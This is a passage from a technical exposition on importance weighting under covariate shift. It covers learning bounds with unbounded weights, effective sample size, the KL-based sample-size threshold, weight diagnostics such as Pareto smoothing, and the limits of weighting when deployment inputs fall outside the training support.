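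This result is about risk estimates, and a learner can succeed even when some of them are poor. No sensible learner would select a hypothesis that is always wrong, and dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n would estimate that hypothesis's risk exactly. In the earlier case where B inputs make up 0.1% of training, the upper bound is vacuous. Suppose that in this case one of the 1,000 hypotheses is right on every input, while each of the others errs on at least 1% of A inputs. To tie with the perfect hypothesis, a flawed one would have to get all of the about 9,990 A inputs right, which has a probability below 10^−43. Both weighted and ordinary minimisation would therefore find the perfect hypothesis almost every time. A large d2 weakens the guarantee, but whether learning fails also depends on the hypotheses and the labels.

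### Unbounded weights

When the weights are unbounded, the Hoeffding and Bernstein margins are infinite, even for two Gaussians whose means differ by only 0.05 standard deviations.

With a single hypothesis this is easy to repair. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, requires only a finite variance, and gives a margin of

√(d2 (1 − δ) / (δ n)).

For a shift of one standard deviation, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.07. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses a bound of this kind in reinforcement learning to estimate how well one policy would perform from data collected under another. The drawback is that the bound depends on 1/δ instead of log(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability. Dividing the 5% failure probability evenly among 1,000 hypotheses gives δ = 0.00005 for each and raises the margin to 2.3.

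Cortes and colleagues found a bound for whole classes, including infinite ones, that needs only a finite d2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R_P(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2^(5/4) √d2 · [(k log(2en/k) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. Apart from the logarithm, the margin shrinks as n^(−3/8), so halving it takes a little over six times as much data, instead of four times for a margin that shrinks as 1/√n.

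Here k is the pseudo-dimension of the class of losses, which replaces log|H| as a measure of how flexible the class is. Given some labelled examples and a threshold for each, every hypothesis produces a pattern of losses above and below their thresholds. The class shatters the examples if the hypotheses in H can produce every possible pattern. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can shatter with suitable thresholds. For the 0/1 loss, it equals the VC dimension of the classifiers. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points are not on one line, but cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so k = 3.

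Multiplying the losses by weights does not raise the pseudo-dimension. A weighted loss exceeds a threshold r exactly when the plain loss exceeds r/w(x), so the plain losses can produce any pattern that the weighted losses produce by using different thresholds. The weights therefore affect the margin only through d2. The theorem assumes that no weight is zero, which makes the two pseudo-dimensions equal. The upper bound still holds without that assumption, because an example with zero weight has zero weighted loss under every hypothesis and cannot belong to a shattered set.

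### How the proof works

When losses have no upper limit, the weighted average of one hypothesis may be far more variable than that of another, and a single limit on the raw error would have to cater for the worst. The proof therefore divides the error for each hypothesis by V, the square root of the second moment of its weighted loss:

(R_P(h) − R̂_w(h)) / V, with V² = E_Q[w² ℓ²] ≤ d2.

Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* compares this ratio to the z-scores of elementary statistics. The aim is to bound it for all hypotheses at once and then multiply the bound by √d2.

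The next step reduces averages to proportions. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral, over all thresholds t from zero upwards, of the probability that the quantity exceeds t. The sample average is the same integral with the fraction of examples above t in place of the probability. To bound the difference between the sample average and the mean, it is therefore enough to know how closely the fractions match the probabilities.

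If an event has a small probability π, its frequency among n examples has a standard deviation of about √(π/n). This makes √π the natural unit for the error. Cortes and colleagues use a theorem by Anthony and Shawe-Taylor, based on work by Vapnik, on deviations measured in this unit. With high probability, for every hypothesis and every threshold at once, the true probability π exceeds the sample fraction by at most ε√π, where

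ε = 2 √((k log(2en/k) + log(4/δ)) / n).

It remains to add up these errors over all thresholds. By Markov's inequality, the weighted loss exceeds t with probability at most V²/t², and a rough calculation with three ranges of t then gives the size of the total:

- Below t = V, probabilities are at most 1, so the error adds up to no more than εV.
- Between V and V/ε, the error at each t is at most εV/t, which integrates to εV log(1/ε).
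- Above V/ε, the sample fraction can be ignored altogether, because the true probabilities integrate to no more than εV.

The sum is εV(2 + log(1/ε)). Cortes and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to handle the integral more carefully and obtain εV√(2 + log(1/ε)). Up to a logarithmic factor, ε shrinks as 1/√n, so this expression does too.

The exponent 3/8 appears only when Cortes and colleagues simplify the formula by replacing √(2 + log(1/ε)) · ε with the larger √2 · ε^(3/4). Raising n^(−1/2) to the power 3/4 gives n^(−3/8). The replacement must be at least as large as the original for all ε up to 1. The two are equal at ε = 1, and comparing their slopes there rules out any exponent greater than 3/4. The slow rate therefore results from making the formula fit values of ε near 1, where the bound is useless anyway. Cortes and colleagues point out that their more precise version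 converges faster but is harder to read.

### Faster rates and other moments

Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, kept the logarithmic factor and also repaired the foundations. The theorem on proportions depended on a lemma about coin-tossing: if the probability of success exceeds 1/n, the number of successes in n trials reaches its expected value with probability greater than 1/4. Earlier authors had used the lemma without a valid general proof, which Greenberg and Mohri supplied in 2013. The three authors also concluded that Vapnik's own proofs for unbounded losses seemed to be incorrect, and gave new ones. With a finite second moment, the margin in their version is

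√d2 · ε · (1/2 + √(1 + (1/2) log(1/ε))),

which shrinks as 1/√n up to logarithmic factors.

The table compares the two margins for Gaussian inputs of equal spread, linear classifiers in the plane (k = 3), and 95% confidence. The shift is measured in standard deviations.

| Shift | d2 | n^(−3/8) form, n = 10,000 | Refined form, n = 10,000 | n^(−3/8) form, n = 1,000,000 | Refined form, n = 1,000,000 |
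|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0025 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.065 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.094 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The first row has practically no shift, yet the margin with 10,000 examples is still more than 20 percentage points. The bound is loose because the theorem is so general, and it would still be loose if training and deployment inputs had the same distribution. The shift multiplies the margin by √d2, which is 1.65 for a shift of one standard deviation and 7.4 for a shift of two.

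If the weights also have a finite moment of some order above 2, the extra factor √(log(1/ε)) disappears, although the logarithm inside ε remains. In the proof, that factor came from the middle range of thresholds, where the tail was only just thin enough for a finite second moment. A finite higher moment makes the tail thinner, so the integral converges. But the higher moment then replaces d2 in the margin, and higher moments are larger. For a shift of one standard deviation, using the third moment replaces the factor 1.65 with 2.72. The resulting margin is slightly worse than the refined form in the table with 10,000 examples (0.41) and slightly better with a million (0.049).

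The same 2013 work covers some cases in which d2 is infinite. If the weights have a finite moment of some order α between 1 and 2, the margin shrinks as n^(−(α−1)/α), again up to logarithmic factors. For Gaussians with equal means and a deployment spread s times the training spread, the moment of order α is finite when s² is below α/(α − 1). The exponent can then be made arbitrarily close to 1/s², but the constant grows as it gets closer. For s = 2, the margin shrinks at a rate of almost n^(−1/4), which is also the rate at which the contribution of the most extreme training input fades. An infinite d2 therefore makes the guarantee converge more slowly, and the guarantee disappears only if every moment above the first is infinite.

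A later refinement keeps the rate but changes the measure of complexity. The bounds above depend on the number of patterns that the thresholded losses can produce on a sample. Cortes, Mohri and Suresh (2020), in *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds*, instead use a covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every loss function in the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them at every sample point. The distance is added to the bound, so a coarser cover has fewer functions but a larger additive error, and the developer can choose the distance that best balances the two. They describe the result as more favourable in general than the 2013 bounds. Importance weighting complicates the use of a covering number because the functions to cover are the weighted losses. Two hypotheses whose plain losses differ by 0.01 on an input of weight 500 have weighted losses that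 differ by 5. Large weights can therefore raise the covering number, although they do not affect the pseudo-dimension.

### The two-Gaussian simulation

In the simulation by Cortes and colleagues, weighting succeeded when the training spread was 0.75 times the deployment spread, but failed even with 5,000 examples when it was 0.3 times. Both distributions were equal mixtures of two Gaussians, centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2) for deployment and at (0, 0) and (2, 0) for training. Labels were positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it, and the hypotheses were the lines tangent to that circle. The weights matter because the vertical line x = 1 separates the training clusters, but separating the deployment clusters requires the horizontal line y = 1.

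The paper's main text defines the ratio of spreads as the deployment standard deviation divided by the training one, but the figure caption does the opposite. The caption is right, because of the condition for a finite d2. If the deployment spread were the smaller one, d2 would be finite at both ratios, 0.75 and 0.3, and the theory would not predict the contrast between them. With the training spread in the numerator, 0.75 is above the critical value of 0.707 and 0.3 is below it, as the paper's later discussion confirms.

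The theorem does little to explain the success at 0.75, however. Cortes and colleagues give only the ratio of the standard deviations. If the deployment standard deviation is 1, the second moment of the weights is finite but above 10^13, and the margin at 5,000 examples is more than a million. Nearly all of that second moment comes from inputs about 16 standard deviations above the upper deployment cluster, which no realistic sample would contain.

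The number of training inputs near the upper cluster better explains the contrast. Under the same supposition, about 0.4% of training inputs, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, lie above the line y = 2, which passes through the centre of that cluster. Their large weights can change the choice from the vertical line to the horizontal one. At a ratio of 0.3, y = 2 is 6.7 training standard deviations from both training centres, and the expected number of inputs above it in a sample of 5,000 is less than 10⁻⁷.

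## How many examples are enough, and how to tell

In the two-Gaussian simulation, the outcome depended on a few training inputs near the upper deployment cluster, so the size of the training set was a poor guide to it. Statisticians instead describe a weighted sample by its effective sample size, which is the number of unweighted examples from the deployment distribution that would give an equally precise average.

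### Effective sample size

Suppose a developer had m labelled deployment examples. The average loss over them would have variance Var_P(ℓ)/m, where ℓ is the loss of the model in question. The usual definition compares this with a weighted average over n training examples that divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. In large samples, the variance of that average is about

(1/n) E_Q[w² (ℓ − R)²] = (1/n) E_P[w (ℓ − R)²],

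where R is the deployment risk. If w and (ℓ − R)² are uncorrelated under P, the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations, d2 · Var_P(ℓ). The two averages are then equally precise when

m = n / d2(P||Q).

For the A/B distributions, d2 is 2.78, so the effective sample size is 36% of n. This means 1,000 training examples are about as useful as 360 deployment examples.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the approximation to a 1992 report by Kong and supply the steps he left out. Kong and two co-authors conceded in 1994 that nothing guarantees that the neglected correlation is small. They liked the formula because it does not depend on the function being averaged, but Elvira and colleagues count this as a weakness. Four models with the same deployment risk of 17% show how much the correlation matters when n is 1,000:

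| Error rate on A | Error rate on B | Equivalent number of deployment examples |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0% | 990 |
| 17% | 17% | 360 |
| 4% | 30% | 240 |
| 0% | 34% | 220 |

The formula is right only for the model that errs equally often on both types. The true effective sample size can even exceed n. If a Gaussian input's standard deviation is 1.5 times as large in training as in deployment, n/d2 is 0.83n. But the weighted sample estimates the input's mean about as precisely as 1.29n deployment inputs would, because the wider training distribution supplies more of the extreme values that affect a mean.

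For a loss between 0 and 1, a training set much larger than d2 is always enough, because the variance of the weighted average is at most d2/n. Agapiou and colleagues prove a version of this for averages divided by the sum of the weights. Their bound covers the worst bounded function, but leaves open whether a smaller training set would be enough.

### The exp(KL) threshold

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) argue in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that sample sizes based on the variance are often far larger than necessary. They find that roughly exp(KL) samples are needed, where KL is the KL divergence, provided that log w is close to its mean, which equals KL, for most deployment inputs.

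Their theorem has an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, let n = exp(KL + t) with t ≥ 0. The mean absolute error of the weighted average loss is then at most

√(E_P[ℓ²]) · (e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr_P[log w > KL + t/2]).

The two terms come from splitting the training examples at a weight of exp(KL + t/2). The weighted losses of the examples at or below this threshold have a second moment of at most exp(KL + t/2) · E_P[ℓ²]. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the first term. The second term accounts for the error from the heavier examples, which is small if few deployment inputs have such large weights.

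For the lower bound, let n = exp(KL − t). The average weight ought to be 1, but for any c between 0 and 1,

Pr[average weight ≥ c] ≤ e^(−t/2) + (1/c) · Pr_P[log w ≤ KL − t/2].

Weights average 1 under Q, so by Markov's inequality a training input has a weight above exp(KL − t/2) with probability at most exp(−KL + t/2). The probability that any of the n inputs has such a weight is therefore at most e^(−t/2). A sample without such inputs represents only the deployment inputs with smaller weights. If log w is close to the KL divergence for most deployment inputs, those with smaller weights are a small minority, and the sample's average weight is usually far below 1.

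Dividing by the sum of the weights does not remove the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider a function that is 1 where log w ≤ KL − t/2 and 0 elsewhere. As a loss, it describes a model that errs on all of these lower-weight inputs and no others. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t/2), the sample contains only lower-weight inputs, so the normalised estimate of the error rate is exactly 100%, however low the true rate is.

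### A hundred coin flips

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the threshold with binomial distributions. Let a training input be the result of 100 fair coin flips, and a deployment input the result of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. A result with x heads has

log w = x log(0.7/0.5) + (100 − x) log(0.3/0.5).

The mean of the log weight under P is 100 × (0.7 log 1.4 + 0.3 log 0.6) = 8.23, and exp(8.23) is about 3,700. The second moment of the weight is (0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5)^100 = 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million, since second moments multiply across independent flips. The sample sizes given by the two rules therefore differ by a factor of about 750.

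They differ because the second moment depends heavily on very rare results. About half of it comes from results with at least 85 heads, which make up about 0.04% of deployment. For a loss between 0 and 1, leaving them out would change the estimated risk by at most 0.04 percentage points. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weight, so these results have little influence on it.

The threshold of 3,700 examples is rough, however, because the standard deviation of log w under P is 3.9. One standard deviation either way moves the threshold to about 80 or about 180,000. With 3,700 examples, the estimate is usually poor. More than half of deployment inputs have 70 or more heads, but 86% of training sets of this size contain no such input. In those sets, the mean weight averages only 0.45.

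The explicit bound is also weak here. It needs about 16 billion samples to guarantee a mean error below 0.28 for a loss between 0 and 1, whereas the bound based on d2 needs 36 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to optimise their error bounds. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond exponential tilting* that the guaranteed error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), while the variance-based bound shrinks as n^(−1/2).

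The result is most informative on a logarithmic scale and for large systems. With 1,000 flips, the KL threshold is exp(82), with a standard deviation of about 12 in the exponent, and the second moment is exp(148). The gap between the two exponents grows in proportion to the number of flips, but the standard deviation grows only as the square root of that number. With many flips, the KL threshold therefore clearly better describes when the method starts to work, though both numbers of samples are too large to collect.

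### Necessary sample sizes for other divergences

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives lower limits of this kind from the fact that n weights summing to 1 can differ only so much from n equal weights. The difference is greatest when one example has all the weight, which gives a KL divergence from equal weights of log n and a chi-squared divergence of n − 1. If P is farther from Q than that, n weighted examples cannot reproduce the difference.

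His theorem makes this precise with two tolerances, both 0.1 here. In the coin example, if there are fewer than about 1,470 samples, then with probability at least one half, either the average weight exceeds 1.1 or the weighted average of log w differs from the KL divergence by more than 0.1. The chi-squared version requires 2.3 million samples, but there the quantity to estimate is the weighted average of w, whose expectation is d2.

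This helps reconcile the two rules. Accurately averaging functions as extreme as the weights requires a sample size near d2. Estimating an error rate may require far fewer examples, because an error rate is bounded. When d2 is infinite but the KL divergence is finite, Sanz-Alonso's chi-squared limit gives no usable number, and he recommends the KL limit instead.

He also tries two bounded measures of distance, total variation and Hellinger distance, and finds them much less useful. With tolerances of 0.1, the total variation limit never exceeds 7 examples and the Hellinger limit never exceeds 110, even if P and Q hardly overlap.

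### Rare events

An estimate with a tiny absolute error can still be useless if the true value is also tiny. If a model fails on 0.1% of deployment inputs, an estimated failure rate of zero is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but it implies that the model never fails. Let A be the set of inputs on which the model fails and P_A the deployment distribution restricted to A. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the threshold for a small relative error is exp(KL(P_A||Q)), provided the logarithm of the density ratio varies little among deployment inputs in A.

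The density of P_A relative to Q is w/P(A) inside A. Suppose all the failures are on B inputs, which have weight 5, and P(A) is 0.001. The threshold is then 5/0.001 = 5,000 examples, which is also the average number of training examples needed to see one failure. If all the failures are instead on A-type inputs, which have weight 0.556, the threshold is 556.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the variance cannot be used to set a sample size. Deployment inputs follow a standard normal distribution, training inputs have half its variance, and the event is that the input exceeds some level z. The variance of the estimate is infinite for every z, but the KL divergence is finite. For z = 2, the KL threshold is about 550 training examples, compared with 44 examples drawn from deployment. For the standard sampler they study in detail, however, the two methods agree closely. As the event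 becomes rarer, both required sample sizes grow at the same rate, and if the boundary of the event is flat, the KL figure is 2/e, or 74%, of the variance figure.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. They consider a sequence of problems in which the event, the distributions and the dimension may all change as n grows. The ratio of the estimate to the true probability converges to 1 if and only if

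w(x) / (n P(A)) → 0 in probability, for x drawn from P_A.

The density ratio w/P(A) must be much smaller than n for almost every deployment input in the event. The condition also applies when the event is the whole input space, in which case the estimate is the average weight. The result for 3,700 coin-flip samples was poor because about half of the deployment inputs have weights above 3,700.

The same condition determines what happens near the KL threshold. If log w has fluctuations of typical size L, and L grows without limit, as it does in the coin example when the number of flips grows, then n must be exp(KL + t) with t growing faster than L. Beh and colleagues also prove that the number of failures in the training set can grow without limit while the estimate stays wrong, because the failures with the largest weights are still missing.

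Someone who can choose Q, as Kahn could, may do much better. For a Gaussian P and an event A on the far side of a plane, Beh and colleagues use the Gaussian Q with the same mean and covariance as P_A. As the plane moves outward, exp(KL(P_A||Q)) approaches √(2π/e), about 1.5, so any growing sample size gives a consistent estimate, whereas direct sampling needs many more than 1/P(A) examples. But the weights under this Q have very few finite moments, and Beh and colleagues conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once n is large enough for both methods.

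### Why the sample variance misleads

Estimating the variance from the training sample can mislead a developer who doesn't know d2 or the KL divergence into stopping data collection too early. In the coin example, about 41% of training samples of size 1,000 contain no result with more than 65 heads. If such a sample has a single result with 65 heads and the others in their expected proportions, its average weight is 0.17, with an estimated standard error of 0.06, although the true average is 1 and the true standard error is about 53. The missing large weights would have raised both the average and the estimated standard error.

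Chatterjee and Diaconis plot this example for samples of up to a million. The true value is 1, so they can calculate the actual error. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small throughout, even where the actual error shows that the estimate has not converged.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that for any tolerance ε there is a sample size n, no larger than ε^(−2) · 2^(1 + ε^(−3)), at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same n works for every P and Q for which the weights exist, and for every function whose mean square under P is at most 1. A convergence test based on the estimated variance would therefore pass by that point even for a problem that needs far more samples. For ε = 0.1 the upper bound on n is about 2 × 10^303, so the theorem shows that the test is flawed in principle but does not predict when it will fail. They have no corresponding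 proof for the normalised variance estimates that practitioners usually prefer.

In this example, the average weight is a warning sign because 0.17 is far from 1. This check works only if the developer knows the weights exactly, not just up to a constant, and has not rescaled them to average 1 on the sample.

### The largest weight's share

Estimating the KL divergence from the weighted sample would probably fail for the same reason as estimating the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore propose a diagnostic based on the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights, which is not itself an importance sampling estimate. They average this share over repeated samples of size n and accept n if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin-flip sample above, the share is 0.32, which correctly signals that the sample is too small.

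Their interest in the subject began with a question from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had used importance sampling to count paths across a grid that never visit the same point twice. His estimates fluctuated hugely as he sampled, yet exact computation later showed that they were surprisingly accurate. For a 10 × 10 grid, the largest weight's average share of the total weight is above 0.2 with 1,000 samples, begins to fall appreciably around 10,000, and is tiny at 100,000.

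They prove that the share must become small if the average weight converges to 1, but a small share does not guarantee convergence. In their counterexample, training inputs are uniform over N points. The deployment distribution puts slightly more than half of its probability on one of these points and spreads the rest evenly over the others, so the special point has a weight of about N/2 and every other point has a weight of 0.5. With a million points and 1,000 training examples, the sample misses the special point 99.9% of the time. The table compares the two samples.

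| | Coin flips, at most 65 heads | One heavy point, not drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight (should be 1) | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Estimated standard error | 0.06 | 0 |
| True standard error | 53 | 16 |
| Largest weight's share | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| Estimated effective sample size | 7 | 1,000 |

Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated 500 samples for each n in the coin example, but a developer with one training set has only one value of the share.

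### The estimated effective sample size

The last row of the table uses the standard estimate of the effective sample size,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which replaces d2 with its sample version. For the 900 A and 100 B inputs, it gives 1,000²/2,778 = 360, as it should. Elvira and colleagues object that the estimate always lies between 1 and n. It can't reach zero when the variance is infinite, and it can't exceed n when weighting does better than direct sampling. In the coin-flip sample it is 7, although n/d2 is 0.0004.

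In tests on the mean of a Gaussian input, with samples of 4, 16 and 256, the estimated effective sample size was always too high when only the means of the sampling and target distributions differed, and the error grew with the shift. When the sampling distribution was much wider than the target, the estimate was too low in the larger samples, so a low estimate does not prove that weighting has failed.

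The estimate uses only the weights, so storing every training record twice would double it without adding any information. It also doesn't depend on what the developer wants to measure. When P and Q are the same, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is n, but the relative error in estimating the probability of an extreme input still grows without limit as such inputs become rarer.

Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the function to be averaged before applying the formula. Only the errors then count, and the result is 38 for the model that errs on 36 A inputs and 30 B inputs. This implies a relative error of about 1/√38, or 16%, which agrees with the standard error of 2.7 percentage points on a risk of 17%. For cases with an infinite second moment, Sanz-Alonso proposes dividing n by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and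 equal weights, which gives 600 for the A/B sample. Both variants still depend on the weights in the sample, so neither would detect the missing heavy point.

### The shape of the tail

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, look at how quickly the largest weights thin out. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights in the sample, taking a fifth of the sample or 3√n weights, whichever is fewer. For n = 1,000 this means about 95 weights. Above a cutoff u, the fitted distribution has

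Pr(w > u + y | w > u) = (1 + k y/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ sets the scale and k the shape. When k is positive, moments of order below 1/k are finite and higher ones are infinite, so the variance is finite if k is below 1/2.

From theory and simulations, Vehtari and colleagues derive these guidelines for the estimated k:

- Below 1/3, importance sampling is very stable.
- Between 1/3 and 1/2, the variance is finite, but the error of the plain weighted average grows considerably as k approaches 1/2.
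- Between 1/2 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but estimates remain useful in practice if the developer smooths the largest weights.
- Above 0.7, convergence is too slow to be practical and the error estimates are unreliable.

For Gaussian inputs with equal means and a deployment spread s times the training spread, k is 1 − 1/s² when s is above 1. It reaches the limit of 1/2 at s² = 2 and the limit of 0.7 at s = 1.83. Although d2 is infinite at both s = 1.5 and s = 10, k rises from 0.56 to 0.99 between them. The tail shape k can therefore distinguish a mild case of infinite variance from a hopeless one.

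The estimate of k describes the tail at the scale of the sample, which may differ from the true tail. A Gaussian shift of five standard deviations leaves every moment of the weights finite, so the true k is 0. But the largest weights among 10,000 training inputs are so uneven that the fitted k would be well above 1. The fitted value is more useful than the true one here, because 10,000 examples are far too few for such a shift. In small samples, the estimate also depends on a prior that pulls it towards 0.5, with the influence of about ten observations.

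*An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* uses the same limit of 0.7 to check whether a numerical differential equation solver that takes little compute is accurate enough for weighting to correct its results. According to the 2022 paper, no change to the weights can compensate for a sampling distribution that is too far from the target.

 

### Checking the weights of deployment inputs

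All these diagnostics use the weights of training inputs, so none can detect a high-weight region that the training sample missed. Under covariate shift, developers often have unlabelled inputs from P, which most Monte Carlo users lack. The average of log w over these inputs estimates the KL divergence directly. In the coin example, 100 deployment inputs would give an estimate of 8.2 with a standard error of 0.4, which puts the threshold between roughly 2,500 and 5,500.

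The exact condition of Beh and colleagues suggests an even simpler check, which is to count the deployment inputs whose weights are not small compared with n. In the counterexample with one heavy point, about half of the deployment inputs have a weight of 500,000, so a handful of deployment inputs would reveal the problem even though 1,000 training inputs do not. The check requires correct weights at the deployment inputs, including those in regions with few or no training inputs.

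## Deployment inputs outside the training support or barely inside it

If a deployment input never occurs under the training distribution, q(x) is 0 and the weight p(x)/q(x) is undefined. If the input occurs once in ten thousand training examples, the weight is defined and the weighted average is unbiased, but most training sets of ordinary size will not contain it. A developer with a single training set may be unable to tell which case applies, and collecting more data of the same kind helps only in the second case.

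### What the weighted average leaves out

Let S be the support of Q, u the probability that a deployment input falls outside S, and L(x) the model's expected loss on input x. The expectation under Q has terms only for inputs in S, so

E_Q[w(x) L(x)] = Σ_{x in S} p(x) L(x) = R_P(h) − Σ_{x not in S} p(x) L(x).

As the training set grows, the weighted average converges to the deployment risk minus the contribution of the uncovered inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1, that contribution is between 0 and u, so the deployment risk lies between the limit of the weighted average and that limit plus u. For an unbounded loss such as squared error, the contribution has no upper bound.

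Suppose deployment in the A/B example also includes a type C that never appears in training, with deployment shares of 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. The weights are 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.444 for A and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for B, and their average over the training distribution is 0.8, which is 1 − u. For the model that errs on 4% of A inputs and 30% of B inputs, the weighted average converges to 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 13.6%. The true risk can be anywhere from 13.6% to 33.6%, depending on the model's error rate on C. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the sample size gives 17%, which is right only if the model errs on C inputs as often as on the others. Weighted training has the same gap, because no weighted loss depends on the model's answers to C inputs.

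*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case with two input features. The first is normally distributed, with a different mean and spread in deployment than in training. The second lies between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in deployment. Every training input then has weight 0, so the estimated risk is 0 for every model, however bad. If the second feature doesn't affect the model's errors, weighting on the first feature alone would estimate the risk correctly.

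For continuous inputs, the exact condition is the absolute continuity that Gogolashvili and colleagues require. Any set of inputs with probability 0 under Q must also have probability 0 under P. Deployment inputs can lie inside the training support and still violate this condition. If training temperatures are spread evenly between 0 and 100 degrees and a machine in deployment always runs at exactly 50, then 50 has probability 1 in deployment but probability 0 in training. The weight does not exist, even though training inputs lie arbitrarily close to 50. Those inputs are useful only if the correct label changes little between nearby temperatures, which is an assumption about the labels and not about the two input distributions.

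### Two labellings that fit the same training data

A short argument shows that no choice of weights can fill the gap. It has three premises:

- Labels are available only for training inputs.
- Two labellings, g and g′, agree on every input that training can produce and disagree on the uncovered inputs.
- Nothing the developer knows rules out either labelling, and the model class contains both.

Take any weights v_1, …, v_n at all, whether or not they are density ratios. Since g and g′ give the same answer on each training input,

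Σ v_i ℓ(g(x_i), y_i) = Σ v_i ℓ(g′(x_i), y_i).

Both labellings have the same weighted training loss whatever the weights, so minimising that loss cannot determine which is correct. Unlabelled deployment inputs don't help, because their distribution is the same under either labelling. The covariate shift assumption doesn't help either, because it holds trivially for an input that never occurs in training.

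The tie limits any learning method, weighted or not. Suppose there are two possible labels and g and g′ disagree on all uncovered inputs. Then each answer the model gives there is wrong under exactly one of them, so its error from uncovered inputs under g and its error under g′ add up to u. At least one of these errors must be u/2 or more. In the example with type C, u/2 is 10 percentage points.

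Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, analyse average error instead of worst-case error. They place a joint prior over the training distribution, the deployment distribution and the labelling, and assume that labels are a fixed function of the input. With infinite data, the learner knows both input distributions and every label inside the training support, but must infer the labels outside it from this knowledge and the prior. It minimises its expected error by giving each uncovered input its more probable label. If that label has a probability of 90% for every C input, the lowest possible expected error is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, and if both labels are equally probable, it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

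Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. If U is the average entropy of the label over deployment inputs and e* is the lowest possible expected error, every learner's expected error is at least U²/4 + e*². When nothing is known about the labels for type C, U is 0.2 and the bound is 2%, although the true minimum is 10%. The bound can never improve on e*, which is already the exact minimum, so in the two-label case U is more useful as a rough index of difficulty than as a bound.

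### Assumptions about the labelling

The third premise is the one a developer can hope to remove. For example, threshold classifiers on a line give label 1 to every input below some point t and label 0 to the rest. Suppose that training inputs lie between 0 and 1, deployment inputs lie between 2 and 3, and the true labelling is known to be a threshold. If the training data contain both labels, t must be below 1, so the developer can correctly give every deployment input label 0 even though the supports don't overlap. If all the training labels are 1, however, t could be anywhere above the training inputs, and the deployment labels remain unknown. A small class is therefore not enough unless the training data also rule out all but one labelling of the uncovered region. In the first case, ordinary training labels the deployment inputs correctly without any weights, as it does when a correct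 parametric model extrapolates.

Mohri, in *Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, presents a bound that makes no reference to the support. The discrepancy between P and Q is the largest possible difference between how often two members of the class disagree in deployment and how often they disagree in training:

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |R_P(h, h′) − R_Q(h, h′)|,

where R(h, h′) is the expected loss when h′ supplies the labels. If the true labelling belongs to H, it is one of the possible h′, so the training risk and the deployment risk of any h in H differ by at most disc(P, Q).

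Suppose that 2,000 points are spaced evenly along a line, and that training draws only the odd-numbered points and deployment only the even-numbered ones. The supports are disjoint, so d2 is infinite. But two thresholds disagree on a single stretch of the line, and any stretch contains almost as many odd points as even ones, so the discrepancy is only 0.001. If the truth is a threshold, a threshold with 1% error in training therefore has at most 1.1% error in deployment. In the earlier example, with deployment between 2 and 3, the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is vacuous, although the learner succeeds once the training data include both labels. The bound is vacuous there because the discrepancy covers every pair of classifiers in the class, including those that the training labels have ruled out.

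*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) studies the weaker assumption that the correct prediction is the sum of a simple function of some features and a more complex function of the others. Under this assumption, a model can make correct predictions for combinations of features that never appear in training. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, a diet lowers it by 3, and their effects add up, a model can predict a drop of 8 points for patients on both without having seen any such patients.

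Their theorem requires finite density ratios, so it covers combinations that are rare in the training data but not those that are absent. For squared error, the usual bound multiplies the total training error by the largest weight. Their bound, which needs some further conditions, multiplies only the simple part's error by the largest weight, adds the total error times the largest density ratio for the complex features alone, and doubles the sum. Suppose the largest weight is 1,000, the largest ratio for the complex features is 2, and the total excess error in training is 0.01, including 0.0001 from the simple part. The usual bound is then 10, and theirs is 2 × (0.1 + 0.02) = 0.24. This improvement depends on the additive form being right, which can't be confirmed from training data that lack the rare combinations.

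### The impossibility theorems

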